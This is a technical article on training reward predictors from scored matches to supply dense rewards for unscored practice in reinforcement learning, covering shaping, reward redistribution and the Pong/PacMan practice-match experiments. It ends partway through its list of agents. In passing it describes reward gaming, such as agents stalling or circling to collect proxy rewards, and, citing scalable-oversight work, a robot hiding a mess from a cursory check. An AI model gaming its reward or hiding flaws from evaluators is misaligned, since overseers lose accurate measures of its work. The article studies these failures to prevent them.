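# Reward predictors trained on match scores and used as a dense training signal

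## Scored matches, unscored practice and the case for predicting reward

A reward predictor is a neural network that estimates how much reward an agent has earned at a given moment. Researchers train it on moments when someone measured the reward, then use its estimates for moments when nobody did. This is useful in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, because the program can usually act far more often than anyone can score it. For example, a robot might practise every evening in an empty office but receive scores only for its daytime work. A predictor trained on the daytime scores could supply rewards for the evening practice.

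### Reward, return and value

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the basic vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. One step later, it receives a single number, the *reward*, and enters a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. If the interaction falls into separate runs, such as plays of a game, each run is an *episode*. A task of this form is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

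The agent's objective is the *return*, which adds up all the rewards still to come and usually gives distant ones less weight:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and later rewards count more as γ approaches 1.

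A reward is what a single step earns. A *value* is what the agent can expect from here on, or more exactly the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows policy π:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

A state's reward and its value can differ widely. Sutton and Barto note in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, that a state may always yield a low reward and still have a high value because states with high rewards regularly follow it. In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A clearly winning position in the middle of the game therefore earns a reward of 0, but its value, without discounting, is close to 1.

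Anyone replacing a missing score with a prediction has to know whether it estimates reward or value. Value depends on the policy. The same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one, whereas a win gives both a reward of +1, so an estimate of value goes out of date as the player improves and an estimate of reward need not. Values also can't be added up the way rewards can. Suppose a network estimates the chance of winning at 0.9, and a trainer uses that number as the reward for every move. Ten moves that left the estimate unchanged would then give a total reward of 9, compared with 1 for a win, so the agent would do better by never finishing the game.

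The *true reward* defines the task, and a *proxy reward* is any signal that the agent optimises in its place. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that is also rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. But the reward for winning is *sparse*, meaning informative at few time steps, and a single number at the end of a long game gives little indication of which moves led to it. A *dense* reward, such as the reward for forward motion that researchers have used to teach robots to walk, is informative at most steps. Dense rewards are easier to learn from, so it is tempting to use a dense proxy when the true reward is sparse. A predicted reward is also a proxy, no matter how closely it fits the match scores it was trained on.

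### Practice and match

A tennis player who hits a ball against a wall plays many strokes but scores no points and never has to return a drop shot. The player practises in order to win points later, against an opponent.

Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Should an Agent Practice?*, named the machine version of this situation *practice-match*. An agent alternates between *matches*, episodes in which it observes the true reward, and *practice*, episodes in which it acts and learns without seeing that reward. The true reward is extrinsic, meaning it comes from outside the agent and defines the task. Performance in practice doesn't count in itself, so the agent has to use the time to improve its later matches. The practice environment may differ from the match environment, for example by having a wall instead of an opponent. A match need not involve an opponent at all. Besides sports,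 the paper's examples include a household robot with free time and a dialogue agent that uses quiet hours to rehearse with human trainers.

Practice differs from matches only in that it isn't scored. The agent still observes states, takes actions and sees the results, so ignoring practice would waste a good deal of information.

A missing reward is also different from a reward of zero. In a sparse-reward task, the agent observes every reward, and most of them are zero. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the difference with a corridor that has a small coin at one end and a large coin at the other. The agent can see the reward for a coin only after pressing a button, and pressing it is penalized. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing the button, since the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. But the agent has to press the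 button to learn what the coins are worth.

Predicting an unseen reward makes sense only if there is a fact about what the reward would have been. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent receives no further rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. This assumption is reasonable when practice takes place in the same environment as the match. It is less reasonable for the tennis player hitting against a wall, because the rally has no winner and it is not obvious what score a predictor should give it.

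### Why scores go missing

Sometimes the other party is absent, as with the opponent in tennis. In other cases the reward depends on something the agent cannot measure. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot's reward may depend on the exact positions of all the objects around it, and a dialogue system's reward may depend on how happy the user is. An instrumented laboratory or a human teacher can supply that information for a while, but hardly for a machine's whole working life. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use a plant-watering robot as their running example. Its owners could praise it for each plant it waters, but they are not always home, and a moisture sensor in every pot may cost more than it is worth.

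Scoring often uses limited resources, such as a person's time when a person provides the reward, so the agent must choose when to request a score. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that observes the reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty, called a query cost. They report that calculating the exact value of reward information is intractable even in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown rewards, so they use rules of thumb. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) concludes that nobody needs to score an action if the agent can predict its reward.

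### The history of the problem

In 2016 Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, wrote an informal essay on what he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In the reinforcement learning version, the label is the reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning, brought the idea to a wider audience the same year. Christiano co-wrote it, and its discussion of the subject draws heavily on the essay. The relevant problem is *scalable oversight*, or how to keep a system's behaviour safe when its designers can evaluate the true objective only occasionally. In the paper's example, the true objective for an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after spending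 a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody will spend those hours on every training episode, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. These signals diverge from the true objective in the cases that matter for safety. For example, a glance at the floor might miss a broken vase or a mess under the rug that an inspection of several hours would find.

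Safety researchers were interested because careful oversight takes a lot of time and effort, so most of what a system does will go unscored and it has to extrapolate from the few scores it gets. Amodei and colleagues worried that bad extrapolation could lead to harmful behaviour. They defined semi-supervised reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of time steps or episodes, although its performance on all of them counts. The scored episodes might be chosen at random, or the agent might ask for scores where they would teach it most. The simplest approach is to learn only from the scored episodes, which they expected to be very slow. One alternative they listed was "supervised reward learning", which trains a model to predict the reward from the state and uses it to estimate the reward of unscored episodes, with some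 allowance for the uncertainty of the estimates. They thought this quite feasible because many existing algorithms already fit estimators that look much like reward predictors. As a first experiment, they proposed showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task to see whether the agent still learns nearly as fast as it does when it sees every reward.

As a side benefit, they hoped that an agent using easily obtained signals to predict the result of a rare, thorough evaluation would have some reason to keep those signals accurate. Hiding a mess under the rug, for example, would make the user's reaction a less reliable predictor of the real reward. This argument holds only to the extent that the thorough evaluation would find the mess.

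Finn and colleagues then turned the idea into a formal problem. They assume a collection of MDPs that share one reward function. The agent can evaluate that function in a limited "labelled" set, while in a larger "unlabelled" set it can gather experience but sees no reward. The goal is a policy that earns the most expected reward over the whole collection. For example, a self-driving car might learn with rewards on closed courses and without them on highways and city streets. Rewards are now missing from whole environments rather than scattered episodes, but the definition keeps the helpful assumption that the labelled and unlabelled MDPs come from the same distribution.

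In the practice-match setting, the practice environment may differ systematically from the match, and only performance in the match counts. The method Rajendran and colleagues favoured adjusts the practice reward according to how much practising on it improves match play. They compared it with alternatives, including a predictor of match reward, which made quick early gains in PacMan but had weaker results in Pong.

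*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes missing rewards by adding a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward at a given step. Language models are also trained on a mix of scored and unscored data. Developers train these models to reason by comparing their answers to mathematical problems with known solutions, which are costly to collect. One substitute is to reward whichever answer the model gives most often, but when that answer is wrong, training makes the model more confident in the error. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 problems with solutions to stabilize training on 3,000 without. Simply mixing the two kinds, with a reward for confident answers on the unsolved problems, added 0.6 percentage points of accuracy over training on the 1,000 solved problems alone. The gain rose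 to 3.2 points when training used only those unsolved problems on which the model's progress over time resembled its progress on the solved ones. The resulting average accuracy of 42.6% also beat the 38.3% of the best method trained on 45,000 problems without solutions. TRAPO fits no separate reward predictor, so it is related to the method rather than an instance of it, but it also uses a small number of true scores to guide learning from unscored data.

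### Why predict the reward

An agent's designers can discard an unscored step, record its reward as zero, or fill in an estimate. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested these options on their plant-watering robot, in a simulated room of 10 by 10 squares with eight plants. The robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it may also request monitoring, which shows it the reward but subtracts another 0.2. The ideal robot requests monitoring only while it is learning.

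The agent with a learned reward model behaved in this way, and it outscored the other two. The agent that entered zeros kept asking for monitoring all the time, because it valued an unmonitored success at 0 and a monitored one at 0.8. The agent that discarded unscored steps asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned only from watering that was scored. This is good evidence that treating missing rewards as zero or as useless can distort behaviour as well as slow learning. However, this task is close to the easiest case for a predictor, since everything that determines the reward is visible in the state and the robot can request monitoring, at a penalty, anywhere in the room.

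A more general argument for predicting the reward, rather than reusing the match policy in new situations, comes from Finn and colleagues. They suggest that a reward function can generalise more readily than a policy because it is decoupled from the rest of the MDP. A change in the wind, for example, alters how a player should hit the ball but not where it must land to be in. An agent with a usable reward can keep learning in the new conditions, whereas a fixed policy cannot adapt to them. However, they add that a predictor fitted to the labelled settings may itself fail in the unlabelled ones, where the agent meets different states, and the predictor had mixed results on their own simulated tasks.

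In some versions of the problem, no amount of match data can determine the right policy. Mohammedalamen and Bowling ran a variant in which monitoring covers only the left half of the room and the robot cannot ask for more. Its observations are equally consistent with the plants on the right needing water and not needing it. These two possibilities call for different policies, so the task is formally unsolvable as a monitored MDP. The robot still watered the plants on both sides almost equally well, because its network predicted much the same reward for a dry plant on the right as for one on the left. The prediction was correct because the designers had applied the same rule to both halves.

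## How match scores are turned into a learned, dense reward

Fitting a reward predictor is ordinary supervised learning. The network receives descriptions of moments from matches, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights until its outputs are close to the target values for those moments. The harder decisions are which target value to use for each moment and how to convert the network's output into a reward. A network can predict match rewards almost perfectly and still be useless, or even harmful, as a source of reward.

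### Fitting the network

During matches, the agent records each *transition*, which consists of the state *s*, the action *a*, the next state *s′* and the reward *r*. The predictor may receive *s*, *a* and *s′* or only some of them. If watering a dry plant earns a reward and standing beside it doesn't, a predictor that receives only the state before the action will predict the same reward for both.

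The usual training objective is the squared error, averaged over the *N* recorded transitions:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i - \hat R_\theta(s_i, a_i, s'_i)\right)^2$$

Here θ is the network's weights and R̂ is its prediction. The output that minimises this error is the average reward for transitions of that kind. If a shot from a certain position scores three times in ten, the best prediction is 0.3. When the reward is yes or no, trainers can instead use *cross-entropy*, which is −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where *p* is the predicted probability. Predicting 0.3 also minimises cross-entropy, but cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes far more heavily. Predicting 0.01 for an event that then happens gives a loss of 4.6 under cross-entropy and 0.98 under squared error.

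Scoring events are rare, and reward predictors can miss them. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) studied this problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a simulation of its environment and plans inside it using predicted rewards. The system it examined most closely, DreamerV3, trains its policy entirely on predicted rewards, so the policy cannot learn from rewards the predictor misses. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, the predictor missed most of the sources of reward, even though the game is deterministic and fully observable. In a simulated desk-tidying task, the predictor did not reliably detect when the second job was complete, and the agent never got past the first.

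Lee and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss. Suppose an episode contains a single reward of 1. A network that predicts it one step late has an error of 1 at the step it missed and another 1 at the step where it wrongly predicted a reward, while predicting zero throughout gives a total error of only 1. A network unsure between two steps can reduce the total to 0.5 by predicting 0.5 at each. But if the reward could fall on any of fifty steps, spreading the prediction in the same way gives 0.02 per step, which is hard to distinguish from zero.

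One remedy is to train the network on the rare events more often. When Lee and colleagues drew half of their training sequences from those containing a sparse reward, the agent learned faster than with ordinary sampling, but more slowly than with the smoothing method described below. Oversampling also distorts the predictions. If an observation is rewarded one time in ten and the trainer repeats every rewarded example ten times, the best-fitting output rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. This does little harm if only the ranking of states matters, but the output can no longer be read as a probability.

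A predictor also needs examples of both good and bad outcomes. If the agent has lost every match so far, a network that always outputs zero fits the data perfectly. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) guards against this by starting to train the predictor only after collecting more than 256 episodes with at least two different returns among them.

After fitting the predictor, the trainer either freezes it or keeps updating it. A frozen predictor gives the agent a stable reward, but it has learned only from the situations in the early matches. Updating it with new matches adds the situations that the improved agent now reaches, but changes the reward while the agent is still learning from it. An untrained predictor can also disrupt learning at the start. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Romoff, Piché and colleagues, 2018) trained the predictor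 and the agent together and found that learning sometimes diverged completely because of a poor initialization. They fixed this by blending the prediction with the observed reward and phasing out the observed part over the first 25,000 of 125,000 updates. Unscored practice has no observed reward to blend in, so the predictor needs to be trained on matches first.

### Three possible targets

The "right answer" for a given moment can be the immediate reward, a reward smoothed over time, or the final result. Take a game of five steps that ends in a win worth 1, with no other rewards:

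| Target | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Meaning of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Reward expected at this step |
| Smoothed reward (discount 0.9) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | How near a reward is |
| Final result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Chance of winning from here |

When a network is trained on final results, every position in a won game is labelled 1 and every position in a lost game is labelled 0. The same position can have different labels in different matches, so the network learns to predict the proportion of those matches that were won.

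Only the immediate reward is independent of who is playing. The other two targets depend on what happened later in the match, so a network fitted to them estimates a value, and that estimate goes out of date as the agent improves. The final result also provides less data than it appears to, because a thousand positions from ten matches have a thousand labels but only ten independent results.

*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) smooths the reward by discounting it backwards from the end of the episode. An observation *m* steps before the goal receives a target of γ^m times the goal reward, with γ = 0.99 and a reach of up to 64 steps. Lee and colleagues instead spread each reward over neighbouring steps with weights that add up to 1, so the total stays the same. With Hlynsson and Wiskott's method, a goal reward of 1 spread over 64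 steps adds up to about 47. Used directly as a reward, these targets would reward the agent mostly for being near the goal.

Smoothing can change which policy is best, even when the total reward stays the same. Lee and colleagues prove that the best policy does not change if each smoothed reward uses only present and past rewards, so that part of the reward arrives late. In their proof, the state can include the history of earlier states. The guarantee no longer holds if the smoothing also uses future rewards, because the reward for a step then depends on what the policy does next.

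A network that evaluates unfinished matches has to train on unfinished matches. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, describes how language-model developers instead fit a reward model to complete responses and then apply it to fragments. The resulting rewards are often inaccurate because the model was not trained on fragments.

### Where the density comes from

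A perfect predictor of a sparse reward also gives sparse outputs. For the five-step game it would output 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the same rewards the agent already observes in a match. The predictor helps by scoring practice episodes, which otherwise have no scores. With 100 matches and 900 practice episodes, the agent can learn from 1,000 scored episodes instead of 100. But the reward within each episode is still just as sparse, and an agent that never reaches the goal in practice still receives no reward there.

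Smoothing adds signal within an episode by extending a reward to the steps around it. Lee and colleagues found that it substantially improved learning speed and final performance on the desk-tidying task, a robot-hand task and a simulated wheel loader. But more accurate reward prediction does not always produce a better agent. In Crafter, smoothing made the predictions more accurate for 15 of the 19 achievements they could compare, yet two of the three smoothing methods lowered the agent's score. Lee and colleagues suspect false alarms, since those two methods require the network to predict rewards that have not happened yet. Smoothing also cannot help much when there is hardly any reward to smooth. *DreamSmooth*'s tasks mostly combined dense rewards with occasional large ones. *SLOPE* (2026) tried the method on a purely sparse robot task, lifting an object out of a hole, and found no significant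 gain.

Predicting the match result is the richest source of dense reward. A match-win predictor is a network trained on final results, and its output can change at every step because almost any move slightly improves or worsens the agent's prospects. The signal comes from comparing many finished matches, so it can be informative even at steps far from any reward.

Some of the learned reward's density comes from the network's imprecision. In Hlynsson and Wiskott's experiments, the predictor trained on the raw, unsmoothed reward gave high outputs only in a narrow area around the goal locations it had trained on, but over a wider area around a new one. These wider outputs happened to guide the agent toward the goal. The method doesn't guarantee this, and a network may equally respond to features that merely accompany scoring.

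A predictor can also help by averaging out noise, even when it doesn't make the reward denser. Romoff and colleagues worked with agents that observe a noisy reward at every step. Such an agent normally updates its estimate of a state's value *V* towards *r* + γ*V*(*s′*), but they replaced the observed *r* with the prediction R̂(*s*). In the simplest case, the predictor is the mean of the *N* rewards observed so far in that state, which reduces the variance contributed by the reward to 1/*N* of what it was. The derivation assumes that the reward and the value of the next state are uncorrelated.

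They then tested the method on six Atari games, adding random noise to rewards limited to between −1 and 1. Without noise, the method averaged 91% of the score of the better of two baselines and fell short of it in five of the six games. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average rose to 182%. At 0.4 it was 524%, or about 245% without Breakout. Each result comes from only three runs. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an estimated reward has errors of its own and is worth using only when the observed reward is worse. By the same reasoning, an agent whose match scores are already clean has little to gain from replacing them with predictions.

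### Paying for the level or for the change

Suppose a match-win predictor estimates the agent's chance of winning at 0.2 in the opening position, 0.5 after a successful exchange and 0.8 after another. If the agent receives the current estimate as its reward at every step, it can earn more by stalling than by winning, because ten steps at 0.8 earn 8 and a win earns 1.

The alternative is to reward the change in score, so that the total depends only on the agent's starting and final scores. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.3, and moving from 0.5 to 0.8 gives another 0.3, for a total of 0.6. Jumping straight from 0.2 to 0.8 also gives 0.6. An agent that climbs to 0.5, slips back to 0.2 and then climbs to 0.8 gets the same total, because the slip gives a reward of −0.3. Staying at 0.8 gives no further reward.

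A dense reward for progress must also penalise lost progress. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on a simulated bicycle that they rewarded for driving towards a goal but did not penalise for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point and collected the reward on each approach, according to Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

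Whether the trainer should use the predictor's output or the change in that output as the reward depends on what the predictor was trained to predict. Rewards are meant to be added up, so the trainer can directly use a predicted immediate reward or a smoothed reward whose weights add up to 1. A predicted chance of winning, or a signal such as Hlynsson and Wiskott's that rises towards the goal, describes the current position, so the trainer should use only its changes as the reward.

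If the reward is the change in the estimate, discounting lets an agent gain reward by raising the estimate and then lowering it again. With γ = 0.9, going from 0.5 to 0.8 and back gives +0.3 now and −0.3 one step later, which is discounted to −0.27, so the agent gains 0.03 in total. Changing the reward to 0.9 × (new estimate) − (old estimate) removes this gain. The round trip then gives a total of −0.095, the same as staying at 0.5 for two steps.

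### Potential-based shaping

This corrected payment is an instance of *potential-based shaping*. *Shaping* means adding an extra reward to the true one in order to speed up learning. A *potential* Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To find what the extra reward adds to the return of a whole episode, write out its discounted sum. For three steps, it is

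$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \left[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\right]$$

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping*. For an episode of *N* steps, what remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

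The starting potential Φ(*s*₀) does not depend on the agent's actions, so if the final term vanishes, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that if the extra reward has the potential-based form, the same policies are optimal with and without it. They also proved that no other extra reward that depends only on the transition preserves the optimal policies in every environment. A different form may preserve them in a particular environment, but showing that requires knowledge of the environment.

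The theorem requires that the agent still receive the true reward, with *F* added to it, and that the potential be a fixed function of the state. If the discount factor is below 1, the potential must be bounded. If there is no discounting, the task must have an end state that every policy eventually reaches and after which there are no more rewards.

Episodic tasks need one more condition. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) sets the potential to zero at whatever state ends the episode, including a state where the episode ran out of time. The paper gives an example with two endings, one with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. An agent choosing between them from a state of potential 0 compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, so it picks the ending with no true reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. This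 happens because the leftover term γ^NΦ(*s_N*) depends on where the episode ends and hence on the agent's actions. A trained network will not produce a zero there by itself, so the designer of a learned potential has to impose it, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

A predictor that keeps learning violates the theorem's requirement of a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with a version that allows the potential to change. The trainer computes Φ(*s*) with the version of the network in use when the agent left *s*, and Φ(*s′*) with the version in use when it arrived in *s′*. The terms then still cancel, unless the trainer stores old transitions and later recomputes only the arrival term with a newer network. Bahrpeyma also stresses that the theorem concerns which policies are optimal. It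 does not address whether a deep network finds one while its reward keeps changing.

Under the theorem's conditions, shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly its potential. If the potential equals the value that the best policy could achieve, every state's remaining value under that policy is zero, and the agent can judge an action by its immediate shaped reward alone. A match-win predictor is a natural candidate for the potential because it already estimates a value. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several basic learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect on the updates as starting the agent's value estimates at the potential instead of at zero. A bad potential therefore slows learning but need not change the policy the agent ends up with.

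Adding a constant *c* to the potential of every non-terminal state should not change which policy is best, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that it affects how well shaping works. This may be because the constant changes the reward of each step before the last by −(1 − γ)*c*, which acts as a small penalty or bonus. The total discounted change is the same for every policy only once the episode ends.

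### A learned potential in three gridworlds

Hlynsson and Wiskott tested a reward predictor as a potential. Their agent moved through rooms divided into square tiles, saw only a 7-by-7 patch in front of it, and received a reward only for reaching a goal tile. It also received an image of the view near the goal. They first collected 10,000 transitions from a random policy in a two-room environment. They trained one network on these transitions to predict the raw reward and another to predict the smoothed version, repeating the rewarded observations ten times. They then froze the networks and added a potential-based bonus to the true reward for each rise in predicted reward. They shrank the bonus from episode to episode and eventually removed it, so that errors in the predictor would matter less later.

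Shaping gave mixed results. In the two-room environment, with a learning algorithm called ACKTR, shaping with the smoothed predictor brought no significant benefit, and shaping with the raw predictor slowed learning. In a small room with a strip of lava, ACKTR learned fastest without shaping. The paper attributes this to the room having so few states that the agent doesn't need guidance. The experiments also used the predictor's inner layers to compress the agent's visual input, which helped more consistently than shaping did.

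Shaping did help in the largest environment, which had four rooms and random positions for the agent and the goal. With ACKTR, the raw predictor plus shaping gave the best results, measured by the length of the shortest episodes. Every method did poorly with PPO, although the same combination again produced the shortest episodes. The smoothed predictor did worse even though its signal was denser. A map of its outputs in the two-room environment shows high predicted rewards in a corner of the wrong room, and the authors suspect that such errors drew the agent into corners. The raw predictor's output rose mainly when the goal came into view, giving a sparser signal that was more often correct.

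These are small simulated tasks, and the agent received the true reward throughout, which could correct the predictor's mistakes. Unscored practice has no true reward to correct them.

### Why shaping alone cannot guide unscored practice

The theorem's guarantee becomes a problem when the true reward is missing. With no true reward and a terminal potential of zero, the telescoping sum gives every policy the same return:

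$$\text{shaped return} = 0 + \gamma^N \cdot 0 - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

In the match-win example, an agent that climbs from 0.2 through 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.6 along the way, then loses 0.8 when the episode ends and the potential drops to zero, for a total of −0.2. An agent that stops at 0.5 earns 0.3, loses 0.5, and also finishes with −0.2. Early in training, an agent might still favor actions that raise the potential because its value estimates do not yet include the final deduction. Once they do, it has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

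*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a milder form of this effect in tasks where the only true reward is at a goal. If the terminal potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal receives the same return, however close the agent came. Unscored practice has no true reward, so all of its episodes receive the same return.

A trainer who wants practice to teach the agent which outcomes are better must therefore give up shaping's protection against the predictor's errors. One option is to leave the terminal potential at the predictor's estimate. The return is then γ^NΦ(*s_N*) − Φ(*s*₀), and without discounting the agent learns to finish practice in the position with the highest predicted chance of winning. Another is to predict the final reward, give it at the end, and use shaping only to guide the agent towards it. In both cases, the predictor's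 estimates determine which policy is best, and errors in them can change that policy because there is no true reward for shaping to preserve.

This is also why rewarding the change in the predictor's estimate, rather than the estimate itself, solves only part of the problem. The agent can't collect extra reward by waiting or going in circles, but it can still be rewarded for reaching a bad final position if the predictor gives that position a high estimate.

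### Redistributing a known return

When an episode does have a score, another way to obtain a dense signal is to divide the score among the steps that earned it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) call this *reward redistribution*. They aim to move each reward earlier, to the action that caused it, so that the expected future reward is always zero and the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward.

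RUDDER trains a network to predict the final return at every step of an episode, given everything that has happened so far. The reward at each step is the new prediction minus the previous one, and a final correction adds the true return minus the last prediction. If the predictions run 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the agent wins, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and a final 0.2, which add up to 1. If it loses, the final reward is −0.8 and the total is 0. Since each episode keeps its true return, accurate predictions make learning faster, but even poor ones don't change which policies are best.

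The calculation is similar to potential-based shaping. Without discounting, shaping with the same predictions would give rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in the won match, omitting only the opening 0.2. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), which trains conversational agents, combines the two ideas by setting the potential to zero at both ends of a conversation. The final turn's reward is then the true score minus the credit already given to earlier turns.

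A noisy predictor can make this scheme erratic, because any jump in its output becomes a reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore use an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. An ordinary network estimates each state separately, so its errors are unrelated and show up as spurious rewards. Successive LSTM estimates rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and mostly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the next. Another problem arises when a late state already reveals the outcome, because the network can then predict the return from that state without using the earlier action that caused it. To discourage this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues feed the network the changes between successive states instead of relying on the full states.

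In one of RUDDER's test tasks, an episode lasts 20 moves but only the first two matter. The best opening gives an immediate reward of −50 and then 150 at the end, while any other opening gives an immediate 50. RUDDER learned this exponentially faster than the alternatives, including shaping with potentials derived from its own redistribution. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than a standard algorithm in 32 and slower in 20, and ended with higher scores in 29 and lower ones in 23. It gained most in games with long delays. The RUDDER paper acknowledges that the method may not be worthwhile when rewards arrive promptly, that very long episodes are difficult for the LSTM, and that redistribution can introduce misleading rewards. *RREDCoT* (2026) applied the same principle to language models, dividing the reward for a correct answer among segments of the reasoning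 that led to it.

RUDDER's guarantee depends on the final correction, which requires the true return. Unscored practice has no true return, so the correction cannot be made and the rewards add up to the network's last prediction. The method then becomes another way of rewarding changes in a predicted result.

A successor suits practice better because it produces an explicit reward for each state and action. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, fit a network whose outputs over an episode should add up to the episode's score. Doing this exactly means running the network on every step of an episode to use a single score, which is expensive when episodes are long. They instead pick *K* of the *T* steps at random, add up the predicted rewards for those steps, and multiply by *T*/*K*:

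$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_{\text{episode}} - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{sample}} \hat R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

The sampling also changes what the network learns. Ren and colleagues prove that the sampled loss equals the exact loss plus a penalty on variation among the predicted rewards within an episode, and that the penalty grows as *K* shrinks. A penalty like this is useful because one score can be divided among a thousand steps in countless ways, most of which would teach the agent nothing. The penalty disappears when *K* = *T*. When *K* = 1 and episodes have equal length, each state-action pair receives the average score of the episodes it appeared in, divided by *T*, so an action that merely tends to occur in won matches gets as much reward as the action that caused the wins. On simulated robot tasks that gave a score only at the end of each episode, the method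 clearly outperformed earlier ones.

Such a network needs only the current state and action, so a trainer could apply it unchanged to unscored practice. But this approach assumes that the score is roughly a sum of contributions from separate steps. That is true of the distance a robot has run or the number of items a factory has produced, but less so of winning a match, where the same move can decide one game and make no difference in another.

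## The practice and match experiments in Pong and PacMan

Rajendran and colleagues tested a reward predictor in unscored practice, where it was the only source of reward. They built practice versions of the video games Pong and PacMan and compared the predictor with a practice reward learned in another way.

### The games

Pong simulates table tennis. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball and scores a point when the other player misses. The first to twenty points wins. The agent's opponent in matches is a simple computer player. The angle and speed of a return depend on where the ball hits the paddle, so a good player watches the opponent's position and aims the ball out of reach.

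After every match of Pong, the agent practises for 3,000 time steps against a wall instead of an opponent. The ball always leaves the wall at the same angle it arrived, and the wall doesn't vary the ball's speed as a paddle would. The agent can learn from this practice to track and return the ball, but not to handle an opponent's varied shots or to aim away from an opponent.

In PacMan, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets for points and avoiding ghosts. Two power pellets let the player briefly eat ghosts for bonus points. A match ends when the pellets are gone, when a ghost eats the player, or after 200 steps. After every match, the agent practices for three 100-step episodes in the same maze, with the same pellets but no ghosts. It can learn efficient routes to the pellets this way, but not when to take a detour.

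### The four agents

All four agents used advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network together with a network that estimates value. The value estimates make the policy's updates less noisy. Each agent received the pixels on the screen and a flag that indicated whether it was in practice or in a match. The match reward was the change in the game score, clipped to between −1 and 1. The agents differed only in how they practised:

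- The match-only agent did not practise.
- The random-reward agent practised on the output of a network with random weights that never changed.
- The reward-prediction agent practised on the output of a network trained during matches to predict the match reward.
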